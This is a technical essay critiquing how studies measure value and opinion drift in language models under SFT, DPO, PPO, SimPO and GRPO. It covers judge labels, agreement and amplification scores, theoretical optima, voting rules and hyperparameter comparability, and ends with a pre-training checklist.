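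The topic labels can also be ambiguous. One of the 11 topics is "family and relationship values". In the synthetic training data, Bhatia and colleagues define support on this topic as favouring inclusive and non-traditional families, and opposition as favouring traditional ones. But the judge's prompt contains only the topic's name, so the judge could reasonably classify a defence of the traditional family as support. This may explain why training the Llama model with DPO on pairs that preferred the traditional answer raised its support score on this topic by 0.18, as well as raising its oppose score by 0.20. On climate change, where the label is clearer, the same training raised the oppose score by 0.57 and lowered the support score by 0.40.

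### Survey questions and majority answers

Liu and colleagues use multiple-choice questions, so they don't need a judge. They take the questions from OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys in the United States, with records of how different demographic groups answered. They compare Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They keep a question only if the two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the midpoint of the answer scale, which leaves 200 questions for the party comparison, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

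Half of the questions on each attribute are covered, meaning that the training data contain 25 rewordings of each, and the other half are uncovered. To test the model, the researchers show it a question with numbered options and record the number with the highest logit, the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability.

Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of questions on which the model's answer matches the majority answer of group 1 and of group 2. The agreement score for a model trained at mixture proportion $p$ is

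$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}.$$

A score of 0.5 means equal agreement with both groups. The amplification score measures how far agreement goes beyond the mixture in the training data:

$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases}\text{Agr}(p)-p, & p>0.5\\ p-\text{Agr}(p), & p<0.5.\end{cases}$$

Suppose 70% of the training examples favour the Democratic answer, and the model then gives the Democratic answer to 81 questions, the Republican answer to 17 and some other answer to 2. Its agreement score is 81/98, or 0.83, and its amplification score is +0.13.

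The maximum amplification score depends on the mixture, falling from 0.4 at $p=0.6$ to 0.1 at $p=0.9$. Liu and colleagues usually report the average score over the eight mixtures from 0.1 to 0.9 other than 0.5, and this average can't exceed 0.25.

The agreement score leaves out answers that match neither group. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by dividing $n_1$ by the total number of questions instead. The results hardly changed on covered questions but changed more on uncovered questions, where 8% to 19% of answers matched neither group. For OLMo-2-7B on the uncovered party questions, average amplification was slightly positive (+0.008) with the original score and negative (−0.029) with the alternative.

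### Top answers and full distributions

The agreement score uses only the model's most probable answer. A model that assigns 70% probability to the Democratic answer on every question therefore scores 100%, even though sampling from it would produce the Republican answer 30% of the time. If 70% of its training examples were Democratic, the model has reproduced the proportions in its data exactly, but its amplification score is +0.3, the maximum.

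The table shows three invented models, each tested on 100 questions with two options.

| Model | Probability of the Democratic answer | Agreement from top answers | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 on all 100 questions | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.99 on 70 questions, 0.01 on 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.99 on all 100 questions | 1.00 | 0.99 |

If models A and B were trained with different algorithms, top-answer scoring would show an algorithm effect of 0.30, even though both models give the Democratic answer equally often when sampled. It would show no effect between A and C, even though A often gives the Republican answer and C almost never does.

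This could affect comparisons of real algorithms, because they produce models with different levels of confidence. Liu and colleagues measure confidence as $1-H/\log k$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $k$ options. It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Model A's confidence is 0.12 and model B's is 0.92. After training on a balanced mixture, the real models' confidence was below 0.25 for SFT alone, closer to A's, and above 0.9 for SFT–DPO–GRPO, closer to B's. Some of the difference in amplification between the two sequences could therefore come from the scoring.

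A rough calculation shows how large the scoring effect could be. If each of a question's 25 rewordings independently gets the Democratic answer as its SFT target with probability $p=0.7$, most of the 25 targets will be Democratic for about 98% of the questions. A model that reproduced the frequencies for each question exactly would have an agreement score of 0.98. Its amplification score, averaged over the eight mixtures, would be about +0.21. The actual averages for SFT on covered questions were between +0.13 and +0.17. A positive score is therefore not enough to show that SFT exaggerated the mixture in its training data.

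Liu and colleagues did repeat their analysis with a score that uses full distributions. They measure the distance between two answer distributions by how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn one into the other (the Wasserstein distance, divided by the length of the scale). If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the model's average distances from the two groups, and $d_{12}$ is the groups' distance from each other, the score is

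$$\text{Agr}_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{d_2-d_1}{2\,d_{12}}.$$

Amplification on covered questions remained positive but shrank for all five training sequences, most of all for SFT alone. Liu and colleagues warn that the sequences may therefore rank differently when the evaluation uses full distributions. Their finding that sequences ending in GRPO amplify least depends partly on the choice of score.

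They also conclude from this check that top-answer scoring did not cause the amplification. But the new score has a similar problem, because it compares the model with the survey respondents instead of with the training mixture. For example, 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans might choose option A on a two-option question. A model that learned a 70/30 mixture gives option A a probability of 0.70. Its distance is 0.10 from the Democrats and 0.25 from the Republicans, and the groups are 0.15 apart, so its score is $0.5+0.15/0.30=1$. The model has again reproduced its data exactly and received the maximum score. Liu and colleagues note that the two parties' distributions are similar on many of the questions, so cases like this are probably common.

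A more direct measure would be the probability of group 1's majority answer divided by the combined probability of both groups' majority answers, averaged over questions. A model that reproduced the training mixture would score $p$, so a score above $p$ would be real amplification. The measure needs only the option logits, which Liu and colleagues already use.

### Models that have no "before" score

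Measuring how far post-training moved a model requires a score from before post-training. Liu and colleagues could not get a meaningful one from their pretrained models, which chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. An agreement score from these answers would only reflect the order of the options. If option 1 were the Democratic majority answer on 30 questions and the Republican one on 20, a model that always chose option 1 would score 0.60 for agreement with Democrats without showing any political preference.

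These studies compare models trained on different mixtures, and normally start the last stage of training from a model trained on a balanced mixture. When these starting models answered directly, their agreement scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 on questions the training set covered, but from 0.29 to 0.67 on questions it didn't. Balanced data therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral starting point on questions outside the training set.

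Free-text questions make it possible to score a pretrained model, which Bhatia and colleagues prompt by adding "Response:" after the question. But the model's text may go off topic, and the judge would probably label it neutral. Some of the drift during SFT could then come from the model simply learning to answer the question.

### Refusals counted as neutrality

Bhatia and colleagues instructed their judge to label an answer neutral if it avoids taking a stance. They looked at 500 WildChat conversations that the judge had labelled neutral and found that 62% were refusals and 38% balanced discussions. So a model fine-tuned on WildChat may get a higher neutral score because it has learned to refuse.

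Refusals can also make one algorithm appear to change a value more than another. Suppose a model refuses 60% of questions about immigration, expresses support for immigration on 30% and expresses opposition on 10%. A second stage of training stops the refusals but leaves the ratio of support to opposition at three to one, so support rises to 75% and opposition to 25%. The drift magnitude for support is +0.45, as large as one would expect from a strong change of opinion. An algorithm that left both the refusals and the ratio unchanged would show no drift. Labeling refusals separately would distinguish a change in refusals from a change of opinion, and so would reporting support as a share of the answers that take a side.

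### Questions inside and outside the training data

Researchers normally keep test questions out of the training data. Liu and colleagues also test on questions that the training data covers, because a developer may deliberately train a model on the questions that users are likely to ask. The two sets give very different results. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's amplification scores, averaged over the five training sequences.

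| Attribute | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Party | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| Education | +0.14 | −0.16 |
| Religion | +0.12 | −0.05 |

On the questions it was trained on, the model leaned further than its training data did. On other questions, its answers moved in the same direction as the data, but by less. Someone who tested only one set could therefore report that post-training exaggerates imbalances in the data or that it dampens them, depending on the set. If the test included only questions from the training data, an algorithm that was just better at making a model remember particular questions would also appear to have a larger effect on values.

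V-PRISM falls between these cases when Bhatia and colleagues train on their synthetic preference data, because the training prompts cover the same 11 topics as the test questions but come from other datasets.

### How stable the scores are

A model's answers to survey questions often depend on wording that shouldn't matter. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey to language models in 6 to 20 paraphrases each. The answers sometimes changed with the capitalisation of "God" or the spelling of "organisation", and the models consistently chose "somewhat important" over "moderately important". Averaging over paraphrases makes a score steadier, but as *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) points out, using more prompts doesn't show whether the model has a consistent belief to measure.

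How an experimenter generates the answers can matter even more. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four models' answers with those of survey respondents in several countries. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, its mean squared distance from American respondents was 0.022 with randomly sampled answers and 0.188 when it always produced the most probable next token. For comparison, the two most distant countries, Germany and Iran, were 0.069 apart. Libovický recommends using dozens of samples and more than one metric.

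Some measurements are much steadier. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested five wordings of each task and found that scores on a standard values questionnaire varied by 9.3% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean), while decisions in concrete scenarios varied by 2.5%. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, reversing the order of the answer options changed the average score by only 0.03. Scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93 when the models chose from fixed options and 0.73 when the models gave open-ended answers.

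An unstable score can still support a comparison if the instability affects every model alike. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave eight models the same 18 dilemmas in two languages. Translation into English shifted the average profile by about 0.20, but the relations between models that the study examined stayed the same. An experimenter comparing algorithms could accept such a shift if all the tests used the same language.

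It is more serious if training changes the instability itself. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which follows how readily models give way to a user's opinion, found that the effect of answer order became more uneven across questions at the DPO stage of one model's training. The study therefore checks each final model before comparing it with others. It correlates the question-by-question results from two answer orders and converts the correlation $r$ into a reliability,

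$$R=\frac{2r}{1+r},$$

which must be at least 0.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33, which is a lenient standard. Even so, one version of the measure failed badly on OLMo-3 7B Instruct. Its results agreed closely between two wordings (0.92), but their reliability across answer orders was −0.01. A check of the wording alone would have missed this.

These checks are still needed when the temperature is set to zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends both repeating and rewording prompts, because numerical differences between runs and unannounced model updates can still change the answers.

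The number of questions also limits what an experiment can detect. If the support score has a standard deviation of 0.4 across a topic's 50 questions, the 95% interval around the topic average is about ±0.11, and sampling more answers per question won't narrow it much. Comparing two models question by question usually gives a narrower interval, since both answer the same easy and difficult questions.

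### A checklist before training

1. Write out what support and opposition mean for each topic, and give the judge that definition. Add a separate label for refusals.
2. Test the judge on answers whose stance is known, including hedged and cut-off ones. Plan blind human checks of equal size for every algorithm.
3. For a mixture experiment, calculate what a model that reproduced the training data exactly would score. If the answer isn't $p$, change the measure or use that score as the baseline.
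4. Score the starting model. If it nearly always picks the same option position, take the "before" score after a first stage that teaches the answer format.
5. Try several wordings and both option orders, set a minimum reliability, and apply it to every checkpoint.
6. Choose the number of questions from the smallest difference worth detecting, and include both covered and uncovered questions.
7. Fix the main score and the sampling settings in advance, and name a second score that will show whether the ranking of the algorithms depends on the first.

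## What each algorithm should do with the same data

Before training any model, an experimenter can use the formulas for the five objectives to predict how each algorithm should respond to a mixture of opinions. The experimenter then knows which differences between algorithms to expect and which need another explanation.

The simplest case is a survey question with two answers, A and B. A share $p$ of the evidence favours A, and the model answers A with probability $q$. The odds of A are $q/(1-q)$, so if the model answers A 75% of the time, the odds of A are 3. The derivations below assume that training continues until the loss stops falling and that the model can set $q$ separately for each question. Real training runs meet these conditions only approximately.

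### Where each objective settles

In SFT, a share $p$ of the targets are A, so the average loss is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q).$$

Its slope with respect to the log-odds of A is $q-p$, which is zero only when $q=p$. The model therefore ends up answering A with probability $p$. The model's starting probability doesn't appear in the formula, so a model that starts at 1% should end at the same probability as one that starts at 99%.

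DPO depends on the starting point. Let $m=\Delta_\theta(A)-\Delta_\theta(B)$, which is the change in the log-odds of A since the stage began. If A is the preferred answer in a share $p$ of the pairs, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta m).$$

This is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m)=p$, or $m=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Writing $q_0$ for the starting probability of A, the final odds are

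$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

PPO leads to the same formula. A reward model that fits the same comparisons exactly gives A a lead of $r(A)-r(B)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raheja and Pochhi give the known solution of the KL-penalised objective, in which each answer's final probability is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

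Dividing this expression for A by the one for B gives the DPO result. With two answers and enough training, DPO and PPO should therefore produce the same result.

The exponent $1/\beta$ determines how much these methods amplify an imbalance in the data. If $\beta=1$ and the model starts with even odds, it finishes at $p$. Liu and colleagues use $\beta=0.1$ for DPO, so a 60/40 split multiplies the odds by $(60/40)^{10}$, or about 58.

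SimPO has no reference model, so $q_0$ drops out. If A and B are equally long, training on balanced pairs should bring the model to even odds, whatever odds it started with, as SFT does. Training on the same pairs with DPO should leave the odds unchanged.

Suppose GRPO without a KL penalty gives an answer a reward of 1 if it matches a randomly drawn target and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, which is linear in $q$ with slope $2p-1$, so the best policy is to always answer A if $p>0.5$ and never answer A if $p<0.5$. Raheja and Pochhi describe the same collapse onto one answer for any reward maximisation without a KL penalty.

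The table shows the probability of A at the end of training, with $\beta=0.1$.

| Share favouring A | SFT, any start | DPO or PPO, starting at 50% | DPO or PPO, starting at 1% | GRPO without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 1% | No expected change |
| 0.55 | 55% | 88% | 7% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 98% | 37% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 99.98% | 98% | 100% |

Under DPO, a model that starts at 99 to 1 against A reaches even odds when $p/(1-p)=99^{0.1}$, or $p\approx0.61$. A model that starts at 999 to 1 needs $p\approx0.67$.

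### How GRPO can stall before reaching its optimum

GRPO can approach its optimum only if the model samples both answers. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group are A. After GRPO standardises the rewards, the group pushes the log-odds of A up by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ if the target is A, and down by the same amount if the target is B. The average push over targets is therefore $2p-1$ times this amount, which is zero at $p=0.5$.

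The push is also zero whenever all the answers in a group agree. With eight samples and a minority answer that has a probability of 1%, this happens in $0.99^8+0.01^8$, or about 92%, of groups. Averaged over all groups, the push is about one-eighteenth of what it would be at $q=0.5$. It may be weaker still in practice, because Liu and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7, which lowers the probability of that answer from 1% to about 0.14%. All eight answers then agree in about 99% of groups.

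GRPO can change a model even when the corpus is balanced. The updates cancel on average, but each one still moves the model, so its answer to a question can drift in one direction by chance. Once the model gives that answer nearly every time, the responses in each group differ little, and the model tends to keep giving the same answer. The average score over many questions could stay at 0.5 even if the model almost always gave the same answer to each individual question.

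The reward that Liu and colleagues use depends partly on the text of the answer. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. If all eight answers choose the target option and one has a small error in its text, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had chosen the wrong option and the other seven were correct. Some updates may therefore correct the text, in which case we learn little about opinion from them.

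Vojnovic and Yun analyse the usual version of GRPO, which has a KL penalty. With this penalty, the starting model still affects the final probabilities, but they don't follow the PPO formula, partly because GRPO's standard penalty behaves like a KL divergence in the opposite direction. Vojnovic and Yun conclude that at a common default penalty of 0.04, the reward may still largely determine the result. Their analysis ignores clipping and describes only the policy at which training would settle, so it doesn't show how long a real run would take to get there.

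### The predictions and the amplification results

Liu and colleagues provide a good test because they started each last stage from a model trained on balanced data. The table gives each training sequence's amplification score in percentage points, averaged over three models and three demographic attributes. The range is for covered questions.

| Sequence | Predicted, covered | Observed, covered | Range of the nine scores | Observed, uncovered |
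|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +21 | +15.4 | +13.2 to +17.3 | −5.0 |
| SFT–DPO | +21 | +16.5 | +13.6 to +18.0 | −6.6 |
| SFT–GRPO | +24 | +8.9 | +1.1 to +15.2 | −7.7 |
| SFT–DPO–GRPO | +24 | +4.4 | +0.2 to +8.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT–GRPO–DPO | +21 | +12.9 | −5.7 to +17.6 | −8.8 |

In the earlier calculation for top-answer scoring, an SFT model's top answer follows the majority of a question's 25 labels. If we extend that calculation, a DPO model's top answer should follow the same majority, and a GRPO model's should follow the majority of its 75 draws. The derivations don't describe how training on one question affects another, so we have no predictions for uncovered questions.

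SFT and SFT–DPO have nearly the same scores, as the theory predicts, because top-answer scoring doesn't measure how confident the models are. At the balanced mixture, confidence was about 0.7 after SFT–DPO and less than 0.25 after SFT.

DPO can make a model confident even on balanced data, because 25 labels cannot split evenly. If the model starts with equal probability on both answers and $\beta=0.1$, a 13–12 split should raise the majority answer's probability to 69%, and a 15–10 split should raise it to 98%. The same chance imbalances would hardly affect a model trained with SFT.

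Both methods scored about 5 points below the prediction. Perhaps the model's answer to the original wording depends mostly on the rewordings closest to it. If its top answer followed the majority of 9 independent labels instead of 25, the expected score would be +15.4, the same as the SFT average. That agreement is suggestive, but the training may also have been too short.

The predictions fail for GRPO. It should produce the most amplification, but the two sequences ending in GRPO produced the least. Their low scores are more likely to mean that training stopped partway than that GRPO reproduces the mixture faithfully, because nothing in its objective favours $q=p$. A model that stayed at equal agreement throughout would have an amplification score of −25, because its agreement would fall short of every imbalance in the data. SFT–DPO–GRPO's score of +4.4 is about 59% of the way from there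 to the maximum of +25, whereas SFT's is 81%.

The differences between models also suggest that training was unfinished. After SFT–GRPO, average amplification was only +2.1 for Qwen, compared with +11.7 for Llama and +12.8 for OLMo. Confidence at the balanced mixture followed the same order, at about 0.26 for Qwen, 0.37 for Llama and nearly 1 for OLMo. Qwen apparently changed little during GRPO. If so, its amplification should rise with more training, which an experimenter could check by scoring saved checkpoints. GRPO and DPO used a much lower learning rate than SFT, which could have slowed them.

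Stage order makes a large difference, with an average of +4.4 when GRPO comes last and +12.9 when DPO does. The formulas show how DPO could leave GRPO with too few samples that differ, as Liu and colleagues suggest, even when the data are balanced. If the DPO labels happen to split 15–10, a model that started out giving both answers equally often ends up giving the minority answer 1.7% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 reduces this to 0.3%, so in about 98% of GRPO groups every sample gives the same answer. DPO can still change the model after GRPO because it trains on stored pairs.

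The only negative score on covered questions, −5.7, came from Qwen3-8B-Base trained with SFT–GRPO–DPO on the education questions. Without that score, the sequence would average +15.2, close to SFT and SFT–DPO. None of the formulas predicts the negative score. Liu and colleagues repeated training with other random seeds only for the party questions, so the score could reflect this combination of model, training sequence and questions, or just one unusual run.

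They also trained models to write out reasoning before answering. Agreement then stayed close to $p$, and amplification became negative for the two sequences ending in DPO. Reasoning may make a model represent both opinions in their original proportions, but the way the reasoning was generated could also explain agreement near $p$. The models always chose the most probable next token, and an early phrase could commit them to one side. If the most common opening came from the majority opinion for about a share $p$ of questions, agreement would be near $p$ even if the answer to each question were fixed. Sampling several chains of reasoning for each question would help distinguish these explanations.

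### Removing an existing leaning

The algorithms differ more clearly when the starting model already leans strongly one way. The theory predicts that training on a balanced corpus will restore equal agreement under SFT but leave the model near its starting point under DPO. Liu and colleagues found both results.

SFT on only Republican answers gave one of their Llama models a Democratic agreement score of 0.00, and SFT on only Democratic answers gave another a score of 0.98. The table shows the results of giving each model one further training stage, where $p$ is the Democratic share in that stage. "Balanced" means a score between 0.4 and 0.6.

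| Further stage | Starting from the Republican model | Starting from the Democratic model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Balanced at 0.5 | Balanced at 0.5 |
| DPO | Balanced at 0.7 | Changes sides between 0.3 and 0.4 |
| GRPO | Republican at every share, even 1.0 | Balanced from 0 to 0.2, Democratic from 0.3 |

SFT fits the formula well. With DPO, each model switched sides only when roughly 60% to 70% of the labels favoured the other side. The formula gives that result if the starting odds on a typical question were between about 58 to 1 and 4,800 to 1, which is plausible after training on one opinion alone. However, a weaker starting opinion and an unfinished DPO run could produce the same result. Measuring the starting model's option logits would show which explanation is right.

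GRPO's optimum depends only on which opinion has the majority, so any Democratic majority should eventually have moved the Republican model. Even a corpus of only Democratic targets did not move it. If the Republican model started at odds of 4,800 to 1 in favor of the Republican answer, it would have had about a 0.3% chance of sampling the Democratic answer even once in the 600 answers it wrote to a typical question. GRPO did bring the Democratic model back to balance, perhaps because that model's answers were less certain.

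Liu and colleagues conclude that sequences with both DPO and GRPO retain more of the original leaning than sequences with SFT and only one of the two. But this comparison is confounded, because every stage before the last in the removal experiment used the original, unbalanced mixture, which gave the three-stage models an extra stage of unbalanced training. SFT on a 70/30 mixture should produce odds of 2.3, and DPO on the same mixture should then raise them to about 11,000. GRPO would have had a much stronger leaning to reverse than if it had followed SFT directly.

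In their other runs, no GRPO mixture shifted the Republican model's leaning when the DPO stage also used only Republican answers. When the DPO stage was balanced, GRPO with 80% or 90% Democratic targets brought the model to equal agreement with both parties, and GRPO with 100% made it Democratic. So whether DPO prevents GRPO from removing a leaning can depend on the mixture used in the DPO stage.

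A few results are harder to explain. For example, the Democratic model was trained with DPO on only Republican answers and then with GRPO on different mixtures of targets. It ended up Democratic when half of the GRPO targets were Democratic, but Republican when all of them were. The formulas don't predict this reversal. A good first check would be to repeat these runs with new seeds.

### When both answers become less likely

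When a question has only two possible answers, lowering the probability of one must raise the probability of the other. Free-text questions have many possible answers, so DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer along with that of the rejected one. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

The DPO loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable, because the loss compares only the two answers in the pair. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers each start at 40%, and training reduces them to 10% and 0.1%. The preferred answer is now a hundred times as probable as the rejected one, so with $\beta=0.1$ the loss for this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.49. Almost 70 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers, which could be neutral answers, refusals or statements of a third position.

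When two answers share much of their wording or internal representation, the update that makes the rejected answer less probable can also make the preferred one less probable, an effect called displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) credits earlier work, including that of Razin and colleagues, with linking displacement to similar answer pairs. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a condition under which displacement happens. In one of its experiments, the preferred answer's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which both probabilities tend towards zero.

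Updates can also affect answers outside the pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a pair also made paraphrases of the preferred answer more likely, while the probabilities of unrelated answers hardly changed. The paper attributes this to the model representing similar answers in similar ways, and suggests the spillover as a possible cause of displacement.

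In a value experiment, displacement could be mistaken for a change of opinion or could hide one. If DPO trains a model to prefer supportive answers to opposing ones, both kinds could become less likely while neutral answers become more likely. An experimenter can detect this by recording the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers at each checkpoint, not just the difference between them, along with the share of sampled answers that take neither side.

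DPO and PPO can also produce different results because only PPO has a reward model to score answers outside the pairs. Bhatia and colleagues trained a model with each of DPO, PPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset in which the preferred and rejected answers usually express similar values. On climate change, the support score rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO but by only 0.01 under DPO. Opposition rose by 0.10 under DPO and fell slightly under the other two. The formulas would predict no difference between DPO and PPO if both had fitted the same comparisons exactly. The gap could come from how the reward model scored new text, from displacement under DPO, or from one run having progressed further than the other.

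### The voting rule inside each algorithm

So far, $p$ has been the share of evidence for one of two answers. When there are three or more answers and the annotators disagree, the algorithm also has to combine their preferences, and different algorithms can rank different answers first.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that fitting a single Bradley–Terry reward model to everyone's comparisons ranks the answers by Borda count, which here means the share of its comparisons that each answer wins. PPO then favours the answer with the highest Borda count, within the limits of its KL penalty, and DPO is equivalent in the paper's analysis.

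In an invented example, annotators choose among lowering immigration, keeping it the same and raising it. 60% rank lowering it first, keeping it the same second and raising it last. The other 40% rank keeping it the same first, raising it second and lowering it last. If every pair of answers is equally common in the data, lowering immigration wins 60% of its comparisons, but keeping it the same wins 70% because everyone prefers it to raising immigration.

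The table shows what each method should learn from these annotators, starting with equal probabilities and using $\beta=0.1$ for DPO and PPO.

| Training data and method | Lower | Keep the same | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on each annotator's favourite | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| DPO or PPO on all three pairs | 5% | 95% | Almost 0% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty, rewarding a match with a random annotator's favourite | 100% | 0% | 0% |

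The annotators' opinions are the same in every row, but the methods receive different information about them. SFT and this version of GRPO use only first choices, while DPO and PPO also use the lower rankings. The result also depends on which pairs of answers are compared. If the dataset compared only lowering immigration with keeping it the same, DPO would favour lowering it, by 58 to 1. Adding comparisons with a third answer reverses that result, even though the annotators' opinions stay the same.

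Even with only two answers, comparisons can lose information about how much people care. Gölz and colleagues therefore measure distortion, the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns. The distortion of a method is this ratio in the worst case. They assume that each annotator prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(b\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$, where $u$ is that annotator's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and $b$ measures how consistently people choose what they prefer. (They call this quantity $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the coefficient in PPO or DPO.)

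When each annotator supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

At $b=5$ this is about 2.5, so for some populations the learned policy would achieve about 40% of the highest possible average utility. Without a KL limit, the worst case for Borda count is at least about $b$, which is roughly twice the minimum for large $b$. It is at most proportional to $b^2$. With a KL limit, the worst case for PPO and DPO can grow exponentially in $b$, and it can be unbounded if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently.

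Nash learning from human feedback, by comparison, looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in a head-to-head vote. Its distortion stays close to the minimum with or without the KL limit. These results are worst cases for a single prompt with unlimited comparisons, so they don't show how much utility a typical model loses.

The voting rule is another reason for an experiment on values to keep each annotator's identity and full ranking. Pooled comparisons show how often one answer beat another, but not whether the losing votes came from a consistent minority or from people who chose inconsistently. With individual rankings, an experimenter can calculate in advance which answer each method should favour, and avoid mistaking a difference in voting rules for evidence that one algorithm learns values more strongly than another.

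## Giving the algorithms comparable runs

Real training runs end after a set number of steps, whether or not the loss has stopped falling. How far the model moves depends on the loss, but also on the learning rate (which scales every update), the batch size, beta and the number of steps. Experimenters usually choose these settings separately for each algorithm, so two runs on the same data can differ in several ways besides the algorithm.

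The table shows the published settings of the two value studies. All the runs lasted three epochs.

| | SFT | DPO | PPO | SimPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bhatia and colleagues** | | | | | |
| Learning rate | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $1\times10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | – |
| Batch size | 128 | 32 | 32 | 32 | – |
| Beta | – | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 | – |
| **Liu and colleagues** | | | | | |
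| Learning rate | $2\times10^{-4}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | – | – | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Batch size | 4 | 4 | – | – | 16 |
| Beta | – | 0.1 | – | – | 0 |

Bhatia and colleagues trained DPO at 20 times the learning rate of PPO and SimPO. Liu and colleagues trained SFT at 40 times the rate of DPO and GRPO. (The rates aren't comparable between the studies, because the first updated all of the model's parameters and the second trained a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA.)

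Equal numbers of epochs don't guarantee equal numbers of updates either. On the 2,500 party examples, three epochs in batches of 4 take 1,875 updates. GRPO takes about 470 updates if its batch size of 16 means 16 prompts, or 3,750 if it means 16 sampled answers, since each prompt gets eight answers.

### Why the learning rate matters more than the scale of the loss

One might expect a low learning rate to compensate for a loss with large gradients (a gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter). With Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, it doesn't. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $\bar g$, and of its square, $\overline{g^2}$, and makes the update

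$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\alpha\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}}+\delta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies both $\bar g$ and the square root by 10, so the update hardly changes. Multiplying $\alpha$ by 10 makes the update ten times as large. A parameter whose gradient stays steady moves by about $\alpha$ per step, whichever loss the gradient came from.

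This matters for comparing DPO with SimPO. SimPO's beta was 20 times DPO's, and its learning rate was a twentieth of DPO's. Beta multiplies the gradient in both losses, so these differences would cancel under plain gradient descent, where the update is the learning rate times the gradient. Under Adam they don't cancel, and DPO takes steps up to 20 times as large as SimPO's. Bhatia and colleagues name Adam only for SFT and PPO, but the software library they used for DPO and SimPO normally trains with a variant of it.

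Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic data contain 9,453 preference pairs, each with one answer that supports a position and one that opposes it. Three epochs in batches of 32 therefore take about 890 updates. The learning rate rises to its peak over the first tenth of the run and then falls towards zero, so it averages about half the peak. By a rough calculation, a parameter could therefore move at most about 0.0044 under DPO and 0.00022 under SimPO. Most parameters move much less because their gradients change sign, and moving a parameter 20 times as far doesn't change the model's stance 20 times as much. Even so, the SimPO run had far less scope to change the model.

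Adam also changes what beta does in DPO. Let $m$ be how much the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers has widened since the stage began. The gradient for a pair is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. Adam cancels the first $\beta$, leaving the weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which starts at one half for any beta and shrinks only as $\beta m$ grows. Beta therefore has little effect on the first updates and more on how far the model eventually moves. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during optimisation. If a DPO run stops early, its distance from the reference model depends largely on its learning rate and number of steps.

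### The sweeps of beta and the margin

Bhatia and colleagues varied PPO's KL coefficient, DPO's beta and SimPO's margin $\gamma$, one at a time, and recorded the share of supportive answers. All three sweeps started from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat and covered three topics. They did not vary the learning rate or the number of steps in any of the sweeps.

As expected, a large KL coefficient in the PPO sweep kept the model near its starting point, and a smaller one allowed larger drifts. This is evidence that the KL penalty limits drift under PPO, but it doesn't show that the penalty explains the whole difference from DPO, which trained at a much higher learning rate.

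The starting model also matters. When the researchers used the same PPO settings on a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, PPO raised opposition more than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics. So neither the penalty nor the low learning rate always keeps PPO still. (The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for its Llama and Qwen models in this condition, so one set may be a copying error.)

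The DPO sweep is harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller beta ties the model more closely to the reference and reduces drift, and they cite the sweep as confirmation. But the DPO objective implies that a smaller beta should move the model further from the reference, because the weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ shrinks more slowly as $m$ grows.

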